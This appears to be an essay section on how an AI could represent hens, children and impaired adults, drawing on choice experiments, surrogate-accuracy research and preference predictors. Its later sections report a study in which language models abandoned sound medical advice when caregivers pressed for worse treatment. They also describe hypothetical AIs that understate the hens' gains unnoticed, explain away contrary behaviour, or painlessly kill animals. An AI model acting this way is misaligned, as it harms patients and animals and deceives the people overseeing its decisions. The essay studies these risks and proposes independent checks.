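An animal that doesn't care which option it gets can easily be mistaken for one that can't choose consistently. Pfefferle and colleagues had eleven mice choose between every pair of five liquids. When the liquids were very different, such as almond milk, water and bitter quinine, no mouse made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. When the liquids were similar, such as water and weak solutions of sugar or salt, 32% of all sets of three were circular, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin. The two tests were months apart and differed slightly in design, but the mice probably didn't care much which of the similar liquids they drank. An AI that saw only the test with similar liquids could wrongly conclude that the mice couldn't choose consistently.

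Some choices that look like mistakes are sensible. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* describes an experiment in which capuchin monkeys chose between two icons on a screen. The icon they didn't choose shrank a little each time and eventually disappeared. The monkeys periodically picked the icon they liked less, apparently to keep it available. The noisy-choice model would count these choices as errors and underestimate how strongly the monkeys preferred the other icon.

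Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a more general 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. Even an AI that favours simple explanations can't tell from behaviour alone whether people are trying to satisfy their preferences or doing the exact opposite. In the simplest case, this is because reversing the signs of both b and d in the formula leaves every choice probability unchanged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend richer models, in which people decide as well as their limited time and thinking power allow. These models may describe real mistakes better, but they still rely on assumptions about the chooser that its choices can't confirm.

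### What recent methods offer

One way to get that outside information is to test a being on a task where the right answer is known. Ghosal and colleagues tried this with simulated people giving feedback to a robot. They gave the simulated people four goals that the robot already knew, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and estimated b from the results. With this estimate, the robot learned new goals almost as well as if it had known the true b. Overestimating b seriously harmed the robot's learning when people made many mistakes. Underestimating it did much less harm, so the researchers advise erring on the low side.

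That advice suits a robot serving one person, since multiplying all of that person's gains by the same number doesn't change which plan is best for them. It can go wrong when an AI adds up the gains of several beings. If the AI assumes a b of 0.25 for someone whose b is 1, it turns a gain of 2 into 8. Calibration is also harder with hens. Researchers could offer them different amounts of grain, but to work out b they would need to know how much the grain is worth to a hen, on the same scale as everyone else's gains. A hen may also be worse at choosing between heating plans than between piles of grain, so a b measured with grain may not apply to heating.

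Other methods estimate reliability and gains together. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this for paid online workers who compare items. It scores reliability from 1 for an ideal worker, through 0 for someone who clicks at random, to −1 for someone who tends to pick the worse item. Only the product of reliability and reward affects the choices, so the method fixes the scale of the rewards by setting their average to zero and their spread to a standard size. It can then compare the workers' reliability because it assumes they all judge the same rewards. In the paper's experiments, the method performed well even with many random or hostile workers.

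This assumption makes sense if the workers are judging, say, which of two summaries is more accurate, but it fails when beings want different things for themselves. A hen that always chooses the barn and an adult who always chooses the house can't both be right about a single shared reward, so the method would treat one of them as hostile and count its choices as evidence for the plan it rejected.

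Two related methods have the same limitation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets reliability vary with contextual information but still estimates one reward for everyone. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies b between comparisons to rely less on choices that probably reflect a bias. Giving less weight to unreliable evidence is reasonable when the goal is to find a common answer. When each being's own welfare is at stake, a low b is a reason to gather more evidence about that being, and whether to count its gains for less is a separate decision.

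A simple remedy is to let each being choose many times and record only the option it picks most often. As long as b is above zero, this will be the better option in the long run. The being that picks the better option 88% of the time needs only 3 choices for its majority to be right about 96% of the time, whereas the being that picks it 62% of the time needs about 45. Each being then gets one vote, which removes the hidden weighting but discards the sizes of the gains. Repeated testing also takes time and can burden the animals. Pfefferle and colleagues propose simulating some of the missing comparisons to reduce the number of tests.

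Designers can also make the choices easier. Conitzer and colleagues argue that the way people give feedback should feel natural to them, reveal what they value and produce something the AI can use. They suggest letting people choose among formats such as rankings, approval votes and rough ratings like "between 7 and 9". On the farm, adults might rank the plans, children might point at pictures and hens might push doors. A suitable format could raise b, leaving less error to correct. But the AI would then have to combine rankings, pointing and door weights, and a hen's effort at a door is not obviously comparable with an adult's rating.

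### What a being would want if it knew more

Even a perfect record of a being's choices would include choices it made out of ignorance. Coherent extrapolated volition therefore relies on what a being would want if it knew more. This can be a modest correction for an ordinary adult, but for a squirrel or a small child it could mean imagining a very different mind, and it is unclear why that mind's wishes should count as those of the squirrel or child.

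Moret would include squirrels but admits that nobody knows what their extrapolated wishes would look like. Humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, so Moret doesn't think squirrels' limits are a reason to leave them out. Every sentient being at least wants good experiences and wants to avoid bad ones, so the AI can start from there. If human minds can be modeled in enough detail, simpler ones probably can be too.

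Moret also answers the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that extrapolation would in effect replace humanity with an enhanced version designed by AI. Moret replies that the AI would upgrade only models of minds, while the squirrel itself went on living as before. Even real enhancement need not end a being's existence. If a squirrel is essentially a living organism, it survives as long as its metabolism continues. If it is essentially a mind, it can survive gradual changes that add new abilities without removing old ones and that preserve its memories, relationships and many of its desires. A person would also have to choose each step freely. For animals, Moret instead requires that the process not undermine their control over their lives.

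This shows that extrapolation needn't destroy the squirrel, but not that the upgraded model represents what the squirrel wants. Moret's conditions for surviving real enhancement suggest testing whether the model still has the squirrel's memories and most of its desires. A model of a squirrel that has learned where the food is would pass easily, but a model of one that can reflect on the meaning of its life probably wouldn't.

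Children are an easier case because most of them will grow up to know more. Parents who have a child vaccinated can reasonably expect the later adult to approve. But one child could become many different adults, depending on how it is raised, and an AI extrapolating the child's preferences would have to choose among them. Unlike a squirrel, though, the child can eventually say, as an adult, whether the choice was good.

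The hardest objection to extrapolation is that some beings have no wishes about how it should be done. Under Yudkowsky's definition, our wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". People often do have such wishes. Someone with an addiction, for example, may want an AI to ignore the craving and listen to the desire to quit. A hen has no such wishes, and neither does an infant or, perhaps, an adult who has been severely impaired since birth, so the designer has to decide for them. A hen given a few more facts but the same tastes would probably want a warm barn, while one given human powers of reflection could want almost anything. For an animal as simple as a worm, whose goals hardly change with learning, extrapolation may add nothing.

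Moret's point that humans can't work out their extrapolated wishes doesn't fully answer this. An AI could work out such wishes for either species, but only humans can give it any guidance on which changes would still leave the wishes their own.

A more modest approach is to correct a being's ignorance through experience and then let it choose again. Pfefferle and colleagues gave their mice 24 hours with each liquid before testing them, so the mice knew what they were choosing between. Hens could likewise spend several nights in each of two barns, one heated and one unheated, before choosing, so nobody would have to guess what a better-informed hen would choose. Experience can't correct for harms that the hens will never connect with their choice, such as a disease that develops months later. To account for those, the AI would have to rely on evidence about the hens' interests, even if it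 conflicted with what they chose.

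## Proxies for those who cannot speak for themselves

A hen can't give an opinion on heating plans, so a proxy has to use evidence such as the hen's stress hormones and the doors it pushed to state what the hen wants or needs. Baum compares this to a vote by proxy, in which a voter who can't attend gives a trusted associate the right to vote. Unlike that voter, a hen, an infant or a person in a coma can't choose the proxy or complain about the result afterwards, so other people have to decide who the proxy is, what standard the proxy follows and who checks the proxy's work.

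### Two standards

Medicine has the most experience with proxies because doctors regularly treat patients who can't make decisions. Doctors usually turn to a close relative, called a surrogate, to decide for the patient. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a 2025 review, describes two standards that surrogates can follow. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate chooses what the patient would have chosen. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate chooses whatever best promotes the patient's well-being.

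Suppose a Jehovah's Witness who has always refused blood transfusions arrives at a hospital unconscious and bleeding. A surrogate following substituted judgement would refuse the transfusion, while one following the best-interests standard would, on most views of what is good for people, accept it.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides substituted judgement into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if they had the capacity. The claim is that the right choice is the one that matches the answer. The question usually makes sense for adults who were once competent, because their past decisions, remarks and commitments bear on it, so substituted judgement is the usual standard for them.

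The moral claim is harder to accept when a person has changed. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy, and supposed that she had earlier signed a document refusing life-saving treatment in that condition. He thought her doctors should honour it because it expressed her view of her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that it shouldn't override the interests of the patient as she is now. The impaired adult on the farm could raise a milder version of this problem. If he used to insist on a cold bedroom but now shivers in one, his old preference is a poor reason to leave the house unheated.

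Young children have no earlier competent self to consult, so the best-interests standard fits them better, and their own views can count for more as they grow up. It also fits adults who have never been competent, although courts have sometimes used substituted judgment instead. In 1977 the highest court of Massachusetts ruled on the treatment of Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia who had been profoundly impaired all his life. The court asked what he would choose if he were competent but took his actual incompetence into account. It upheld the decision to withhold chemotherapy, partly because he wouldn't have understood why people were making him suffer. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns his welfare, and nobody had any evidence of what he would have valued if competent.

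Hens are in the same position, so their proxy should ask what is good for them and treat their choices as evidence about it, without imagining what a hen would say if it could reason about heating budgets.

### How accurate surrogates are

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler summarise their 2006 review of surrogate accuracy, which covered 16 studies with the same basic design. Researchers described a hypothetical illness to patients and asked whether they would want a particular treatment. Separately, they asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, recovery is unlikely, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stops.

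The studies used 151 scenarios, more than 90% of them about treatments needed to save or sustain life. In total, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 paired answers, and the surrogates correctly predicted the patients' answers about 68% of the time.

The two most popular remedies didn't make surrogates more accurate. Those chosen by patients did no better than next of kin appointed under state law, and discussing treatment beforehand made no difference. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate than surrogates. According to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, earlier discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), a review, gives a median accuracy of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. It also includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs that linked earlier discussions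 to a 29% increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study of 60 pairs in which surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss their values predicted better than those who hadn't. Discussion may help in some settings, but designers can't rely on it.

Even these modest percentages can flatter surrogates, because some choices are easy to predict for anyone. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013) asked 200 pairs about treatments for a stroke. In the first scenario, which offered a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and surrogates predicted that 195 would. With numbers like these, two people answering independently would agree about 95% of the time. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

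kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the first scenario, kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. Only five patients refused the drug, and their surrogates predicted only one of those refusals. In the fourth scenario, which offered a place in a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02. The surrogates knew what patients generally want but had little idea which patients wanted something different.

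Surrogates' own wishes also affect their decisions. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Some of their errors could come from differences in how much risk the two partners would accept, rather than from misjudging the partner's wishes. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so even a surrogate who once knew a patient's views perfectly could later be wrong.

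Errors of this size could change the result on the farm. In the earlier vote, proxies voted for the hens, and the barn got 20 votes, the house 9 and the laboratory 1. Suppose each hen has its own proxy, each proxy has a 68% chance of voting for the barn, and those who get it wrong vote for the house. On average the barn gets 13.6 votes and the house gets 15.4. The barn needs at least 15 correct proxies to win, which happens about 34% of the time. A single proxy casting all 20 votes would have a 68% chance of heating the barn, but if it was wrong, it would cast all 20 votes wrongly.

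The 68% figure comes from relatives predicting the wishes of adults. Nobody knows the equivalent for hens, because a researcher can't ask a hen what it would want in a hypothetical barn and compare the answer with its proxy's.

### Predicting wishes from data

A rule that ignores who the patient is can do as well as a close relative. Shalowitz and colleagues tried one based on surveys of Americans. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and that they otherwise don't. In the scenarios where the authors could test it, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. (Surrogates did better here than in the full review, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

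In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then use an incapacitated patient's characteristics, such as age, education and religion, to estimate what that patient would want.

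*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reported the first machine-learning version. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used data likely to be in health records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. This comparison is more informative than comparing 70.6% with the 68% in the older review, because the models and partners made predictions about the same people.

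Critics object that a decision based on what similar people want doesn't respect the patient as an individual, even if it is usually correct. On the strictest view, a surrogate should consider only the reasons and evidence that the patient would have considered. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, try to meet this objection with a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on text by or about one patient. The text could include emails, health records, past treatment decisions and answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses. Developers could give the medically relevant parts more weight by repeating them more often in training.

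In one example, S, a 26-year-old woman, is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population model might predict that most young women with her background would want it to stop. A personalised model might infer from her own writing that she would want it to continue. It would also estimate how strong her preference was and how much she would have wanted her family involved in the decision.

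Whether a model can predict a patient's preferences depends on how much it can learn about one person from general information. Earp and colleagues are optimistic in their 2026 reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They note that two of those critics, Starke and Jox, later helped develop the Swiss model. They also cite an experiment in which language models trained on interviews predicted people's survey answers with about 85% accuracy.

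In the experiment, the models reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But a model can score well without any information about the person by giving the average answer to each question. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) therefore subtracted the average answer and checked whether models could predict how each person differed from it. In all four of their datasets, giving everyone the average answer was more accurate than using the model's personalised predictions.

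One dataset included people who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, which allowed the researchers to separate lasting differences from noise. About 61% of the variation in how people differed from the average was stable, and the model accounted for about 5%. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, such as an otherwise ordinary person's love of jazz and hatred of cilantro. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas a person's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Fine-tuning made two models worse at recovering it, but they were trained on many people's answers rather than one person's, so this wasn't a direct test of what Earp and colleagues propose.

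Results look better for medical choices, but they come from synthetic patients. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, had GPT-4 predict which of two kidneys a patient would accept. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient and 80.0% after seeing five. A statistical model fitted to real patients had generated the choices of the 605 synthetic patients, so these choices may have been more regular than real people's choices.

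*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) objects that a personalised predictor is reliable only if the patient's data already contain the relevant preferences, and the contrast between general profiles and earlier answers supports this objection. For people who will probably lose capacity, the best preparation may be to ask them specific questions now and keep the answers. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) also warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients, so a predictor trained on those records could be least accurate for people who already have the least influence over their care.

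No test so far has checked predictions against what incapacitated patients want, and Earp and colleagues explain why this may be impossible. Some patients die, and those who recover may give a different answer from the one they would have given before. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* (2025) describes a project at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, where researchers plan to ask survivors whether the model chose correctly. They hope for about two-thirds accuracy, which is roughly what relatives achieve.

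Predicting the average is a serious failing in a proxy for one patient, but it does less harm when an AI only needs a total. The 20 hens on the farm have a combined gain of 40 from the barn, and an AI that assigned each hen the average gain of 2 would get the right total even if some gained 1 and others 3. The impaired adult is the only one of his kind on the farm, so no other errors offset his proxy's mistakes. However, a language model can learn the average human answer from the many answers people have written down, while its average for hens has to come from what humans have said about them.

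### Extra votes for parents

A society can give a child's vote to a proxy instead of asking the proxy to report the child's interests. The demographer Paul Demeny suggested this in 1986 to make governments in countries with low birth rates pay more attention to families. Under Demeny voting, parents vote on their children's behalf until the children are old enough to vote. Two parents can each cast half of a child's vote, so a couple with three children would have five votes in total, including their own.

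Germany, Japan and Hungary have discussed the idea, but none has adopted it for national elections. Cross-party groups in the German parliament proposed a right to vote from birth in 2003 and 2008, and economists in Japan have considered Demeny voting as a response to the country's ageing electorate. Hungary's governing party considered an extra vote for mothers in 2011 and then dropped it.

The argument for letting parents vote on their children's behalf is strongest where parents and children want the same thing and other voters don't, as with school budgets. Parents also usually know their children best, and they already make most other decisions for them, including medical ones that matter far more than a single vote.

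The main objection to Demeny voting, in which parents cast votes for their children, is that it gives parents power without ensuring that they use it for the child. Take a town with 100 adults, 40 of whom are parents and have 40 children between them. The parents have 40% of the votes under ordinary rules and 57% under Demeny voting, which is enough to outvote everyone else on any subject. Nothing stops them from using the extra votes to lower taxes for people their own age. Because the ballot is secret, no one can check how they voted. A court can overrule a parent who refuses a child's blood transfusion, but it has no similar way to correct a vote.

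Even well-meaning parents may vote for what they believe rather than what their children would. Baum notes that young people tend to be more accepting of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people than their elders are. A parent who votes twice according to older views isn't acting selfishly, but the result moves further from what the young think. (Letting older children vote for themselves would avoid this, though it raises separate questions about competence.)

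On the farm, extra votes would do no harm, because a warm house is the best plan for both the children and the ordinary adults. But the AI could not learn from the votes how much the children gain. To find out, it can ask their parents and count the children's gains separately, without giving the parents more influence over the rest of the decision.

### Supporting a person instead of replacing them

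Many disabled people object to proxies altogether. Under traditional guardianship, a court could declare an adult incompetent and let someone else decide where the person lived, what medical treatment they had and how they spent their money. Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, instead recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The law must therefore treat their decisions as valid, and states must provide any support they need to make those decisions.

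Suppose a man with an intellectual disability has to choose between two flats. A supporter might visit both with him, explain the rent using pictures, notice that he relaxes in one and becomes anxious in the other, and help him tell the landlord what he has decided. The supporter affects how he forms and states his choice, but the choice is legally his. Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 passed laws that largely replaced guardianship of disabled adults with such arrangements.

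In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities said that states must abolish systems in which someone else decides according to a disabled person's "best interests". If nobody can discover what a person wants despite significant efforts, the committee said, supporters should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. Some psychiatrists and lawyers replied that this would leave people in danger, for example when a severe mental illness makes someone refuse treatment they would normally accept. When Canada ratified the convention, it reserved the right to keep using substitute decision-makers in appropriate circumstances.

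People with the most profound impairments are the hardest case. Supporters can interpret a smile, a sound or a turned head as a preference about food or company, but it is much harder to find a view about surgery or the sale of a house in such signs. A supporter who interprets them that way is making the decision, and calling it support makes that power harder to notice and check. Defenders of the committee's view can answer that proxies have often given up too early on finding out what the person wants, and that a duty to look for the person's will makes them try harder. The dementia study described earlier supports them, since most of its participants could rate their own quality of life.

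Both sides should worry about supporters who unknowingly express their own thoughts instead of those of the person they support. In facilitated communication, a helper steadies the hand or arm of a disabled person who types. In the early 1990s, researchers showed the person and the helper different pictures and asked the person to type what they saw. The typed word repeatedly described the helper's picture. The helpers were sincere and often devoted, and many did not know they were writing the messages.

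An AI could offer more support than human helpers can, for example by explaining the heating plans in many forms and allowing as much time as a person needs. But its choice of words and pictures could influence the answer, so it should repeat the question in different forms and check whether the answer stays the same. For the few people whose will remains unknown, a proxy that openly follows the best-interests standard seems safer than one that presents its own judgement as theirs.

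### Speaking for animals

The most familiar way to represent animals is through a trustee, who has a legal duty to act for their good. The Swiss canton of Zurich employed a lawyer for animals in criminal cases from the early 1990s until 2010. Antoine Goetschel, the last to hold the post, once represented a pike that an angler had taken about ten minutes to land, and lost. In 2010 about 70% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to give every canton such a lawyer, and Zurich abolished its own. A trustee can enforce the laws that protect animals but has little power to change them, and humans can end the arrangement at any time.

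Reserved seats would let animals' representatives help make laws. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane has argued for animal representatives in legislatures, and Baum mentions similar proposals for future generations. On the farm, the humans cast nine votes for the house and one for the laboratory. One seat for the hens would not change the outcome, while ten would be enough to heat the barn. So whoever sets the number of seats largely decides the result. The hens also can't vote out a representative who ignores them.

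In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka start from the animals' own agency. From work on disability they borrow the idea of dependent agency, that people can have and express a view of their own good even if they need others to interpret it and act on it. They apply this idea to domesticated animals, whom they regard as fellow citizens. A dog that pulls towards the park, avoids one neighbour and seeks out another shows the people who know it something about how it wants to live. Those people's job is to learn its signals, offer it real options and change the arrangement when it objects.

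For the farm, this would mean acting on barn trials like the one suggested earlier, which give a trustee much better evidence than guessing from an office. But dependent agency also relies on trust and close acquaintance, which are easier to find in a home than in a shed with thousands of birds. It also shares a limit with those trials, because hens can't respond to distant risks such as disease. Donaldson and Kymlicka don't extend this model to wild animals, who they think should mostly run their own lives as members of sovereign communities.

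These approaches can work together. The hens' behaviour can provide the evidence, a trustee can add what is known about their long-term interests, and seats or some other share of influence can make decision-makers take notice.

### Choosing and checking the proxy

People who can choose their own proxy have a good reason to be allowed to, even though it doesn't seem to make the proxy better at predicting their wishes. They can care about who decides for them, which Earp and colleagues call a preference about process, as well as about what is decided. When patients haven't chosen a proxy, most American states use a fixed list of relatives. Someone else has to choose a proxy for infants and animals, and the people nearest to them often have a stake in the result.

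All ten humans on the farm gain more from a warm house than from a warm barn, so none of them would be a disinterested proxy for the hens. A proxy wouldn't have to lie very much to change the outcome. If they reported each hen's gain as anything below 1.5 instead of the true 2, the barn's total would fall below the house's and the AI would heat the house. An outside veterinarian would be a better choice, as long as the residents don't decide whether to renew the vet's contract.

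A proxy with a stake in the decision can also mislead an AI that relies on it for instructions. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 simulated medical cases in which a caregiver sought advice for a child, an animal or an elderly parent. Language models played the doctor or vet. The caregiver asked what to do in some conversations and kept asking for a worse treatment in others, while the facts about the patient stayed the same.

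In cases where the model had initially given appropriate advice, GPT-5.6 Sol gave inappropriate advice within five exchanges in 3.9% of neutral conversations and 33.9% of conversations where the caregiver wanted the worse option. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 19.3% and 70.2%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 offered unnecessary acid-reducing medicine for an infant who was spitting up, while still stating its medical objections.

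These numbers probably overstate the effect, because another language model judged the answers. On a smaller set of matched conversations, the difference between the two conditions was 46.7 percentage points when that model judged them, and 20.0 and 16.7 points when two medical trainees did. The caregiver's wishes still made the advice worse according to all three sets of judgments.

Who made the request also made little difference to the models' advice. In cases involving elderly patients, requests for the worse option increased inappropriate advice by 35.4 points when they came from the patient and by 33.4 points when they came from an adult child. A patient may have a right to choose a worse treatment, but a caregiver has a much weaker claim to choose it for them. When caregivers pressed for the worse option, the models rarely suggested finding out what the patient wanted. They did so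 in 12.6% of the answers where the advice first became inappropriate and in 17.5% of the final answers where it had stayed appropriate. In the paediatric cases, adding an instruction to put the patient's care first helped only partly. It reduced Claude Sonnet 5's rate of inappropriate advice from 56.7% to 42.1% when the caregiver combined the request with fear, appeals to authority or similar pressure.

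Checking a proxy requires some evidence that the proxy doesn't control. For hens, an inspector could run choice tests between types of flooring, ask the proxy to predict the results without seeing them, and replace a proxy that did badly. Good predictions about flooring don't guarantee good judgement about disease, but a proxy that can't predict which floor the hens prefer should not speak for them on harder questions. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities offers a model for other checks. It requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, and regular review by an independent and impartial body.

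### When the AI is both proxy and decision-maker

An AI proxy might seem free of conflicts of interest, since it doesn't eat animal products or share a home with animals. *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* argues that AI systems would be better custodians of animals than humans. Humans want animals' meat, milk and habitats, and they know little about how to improve the lives of wild animals. An AI could study far more data and might notice signs of suffering that people have missed.

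But an AI that has nothing to gain from the hens can still serve an owner or developer who does. The farmer who pays for the system may prefer one that reports that the hens are comfortable. The AI's training also comes largely from humans, and Mishra and colleagues show how easily a user can move a model away from advice it would otherwise give.

A further problem arises when the same AI estimates the hens' gains and decides what to heat. When a human proxy tells the AI that each hen would gain 2 from a warm barn, the proxy can object if the AI then heats the house instead. If the AI supplies the number itself, it can give a low estimate and leave the barn cold. Reviewers would see a correct sum and have no reason to object.

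Under the same paper's proposal, an AI could also override animals' short-term preferences when it has worked out what is good for them in the long run. Overriding them is sometimes right, as when an animal would make a wound worse by licking it. But an AI with that power can explain away any behaviour that contradicts it. If the hens crowd into a heated barn, it can say that they don't know what is good for them. The paper warns of an extreme version, in which an AI ends animals' suffering by painlessly killing them all.

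As a safeguard, a separate system, answerable to someone other than the farmer, could estimate the hens' gains and publish them before the decision-making AI compares the plans. It should keep its record of what the hens chose separate from its judgement of what is good for them, so that a reviewer can see each time it overrules their choices. But two systems built on the same language model may make the same mistakes, so the reviewer would still need independent evidence, such as a veterinarian's examination of the birds.

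The AI's decisions also affect what it can learn later. If it underestimates the hens' gains and leaves the barn cold, the hens never experience a heated barn and so never get to choose it. Its records will contain nothing to show that the estimate was wrong. Somebody would have to heat the barn for a few nights to find out, even though the AI estimates that the heat would do more good in the house.

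## Putting gains and losses on a common scale

Even if every proxy on the farm reported preferences perfectly, the AI could not choose a plan. Each hen ranks the barn first and each child ranks the house first, but these rankings don't show how a hen's gain compares in size with a child's. The AI needs a common scale to compare them, and we simply assumed one in the farm table.

Economists once commonly denied that different people's gains and losses could be put on a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Arrow's opinion that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The economist Amartya Sen instead concluded from Arrow's theorem that voters can manage with rankings, but a planner who wants to know which option is best for a population may also need measures of welfare that allow comparisons between people.

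### Two otters and a conversion rate

*Welfare comparisons within and across species* (Browning, 2023) describes a zoo manager who can buy either a heated rock for one lion or new logs for ten lungfish. Scientists can measure each animal's welfare on its own scale, but they lack a formula for converting lion units into lungfish units, like the one that converts inches into centimetres.

The problem arises even within a species. Browning used to work with two otters, Paddy and Sneezy. If each gets some crayfish, Paddy's combined response in calls and heart rate might score 200 and Sneezy's 100. Paddy may enjoy crayfish twice as much, or may just react more strongly to the same pleasure. The score depends on both the pleasure and the strength of the reaction to it, and more observations of the same kind won't separate the two. The same problem arises with reliability and gain in the noisy-choice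 model.

Researchers can get further only by assuming that one of the unknowns is the same for both otters. They might assume equal capacity, meaning that the otters' best states are equally good and their worst equally bad. If Paddy's scores run from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180, both crayfish scores lie about 55% of the way up each otter's range, so the otters enjoy their meal equally. Or they might assume equal response, meaning that a given score reflects the same amount of pleasure in either otter. Then Paddy enjoys the crayfish twice as much.

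For two otters, similar brains and a shared evolutionary history give some support to both assumptions. Using several indicators can help decide between them. If Paddy scores higher on many indicators that the body produces by separate routes, she probably feels more. If the indicators disagree, the otters probably differ in how they react.

The support is much weaker between species. Mice urinate in new surroundings to mark them with scent, while rats do it out of fear. Prey animals often stay silent when in pain, because noise would reveal their weakness to predators. Browning doubts that either assumption holds for lions and lungfish, and suggests that in such cases people may have to agree on how much each animal counts or use a rule that needs no comparisons. The usual example is the Pareto rule, under which a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody. It cannot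 rank the three farm plans, because switching from any of them to another makes somebody worse off.

### The same range for everyone

The zero-one rule applies the assumption of equal capacity to everyone. It gives each being's worst option a score of 0 and its best option a score of 1, and places the others in proportion:

score = (gain − lowest gain) / (highest gain − lowest gain)

A child on the farm gains 0, 5 and 2 from the three plans, so the barn scores 2/5, or 0.4. An ordinary adult gains 1, 4 and 1, so the house scores 1 and the other two plans score 0.

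| Who | How many | L | H | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced adult | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Ordinary adults | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Children | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Adult with a severe cognitive impairment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Hens | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total over all 30** | | **1** | **9.1** | **21.4** |

The barn still wins, and by a much larger proportion than under the plain sums of 53 and 43. The enhanced adult's interest in the laboratory falls from 30 to 1, and would still be 1 if the laboratory were worth 3,000 points to that adult.

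This ceiling can also make the AI overlook emergencies. Suppose the impaired adult would die of cold in an unheated house, so that his gain from heating it is 500 instead of 5. The plain sum for the house rises to 538, and the AI heats it. Under the zero-one rule, he still adds only 1 to the house's total, so the AI heats the barn.

The result also depends on which plans are on the list. A fourth plan might give the humans nothing and leave the hens out in the snow, where each hen would lose 38 points. Nobody would choose it, but including it stretches each hen's scale from 2 points to 40, so the difference between a warm barn and a cold one shrinks from 1 to 0.05. The totals are now 28.1 for the house, 22.9 for the barn and 21.5 for the laboratory. An owner who wanted to heat the house could get that result by proposing this fourth plan. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on methods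 of this kind, notes that no normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator can be independent of irrelevant options or immune to lying.

A designer can reduce these problems by measuring each being's range over everything that could happen to it, instead of only over the plans being considered. Dying of cold would then take up much of the impaired adult's scale, while a warm house would take up very little of an ordinary adult's scale.

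### Hausman's argument

Hausman (1995) discusses this broader rule in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Earlier writers had defended the zero-one rule as fair, but Hausman derives it from a theory on which people's welfare is the extent to which the world matches their preferences.

If two people, Ira and Jill, are each at the very bottom of their own ranking, neither has any preference satisfied, so neither can have less satisfaction than the other. By the same reasoning, they are equally well off if both are at the top. Someone who says that Jill's worst is worse than Ira's must be thinking of something besides preferences, such as how much she suffers. So if preferences have a top and a bottom and can be expressed in cardinal numbers, the only correct way to compare Ira and Jill is by how far up their own scale each of them is.

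Even this isn't possible with rankings alone. Counting the options above and below each person's position doesn't solve the problem, because the count depends on how finely one divides the options. Once gambles between options are included, there are infinitely many options on both sides.

Hausman thinks the rule conflicts with how people judge welfare, and he treats this as a reason to reject the theory that leads to it. For example, someone who can imagine extraordinary bliss has a longer scale, so an ordinary comfortable life sits lower on it. The rule therefore counts that person as worse off than an unimaginative neighbour living the same life. On the farm, an enhanced adult who could imagine pleasures that no one else there could understand might count as the worst-off resident.

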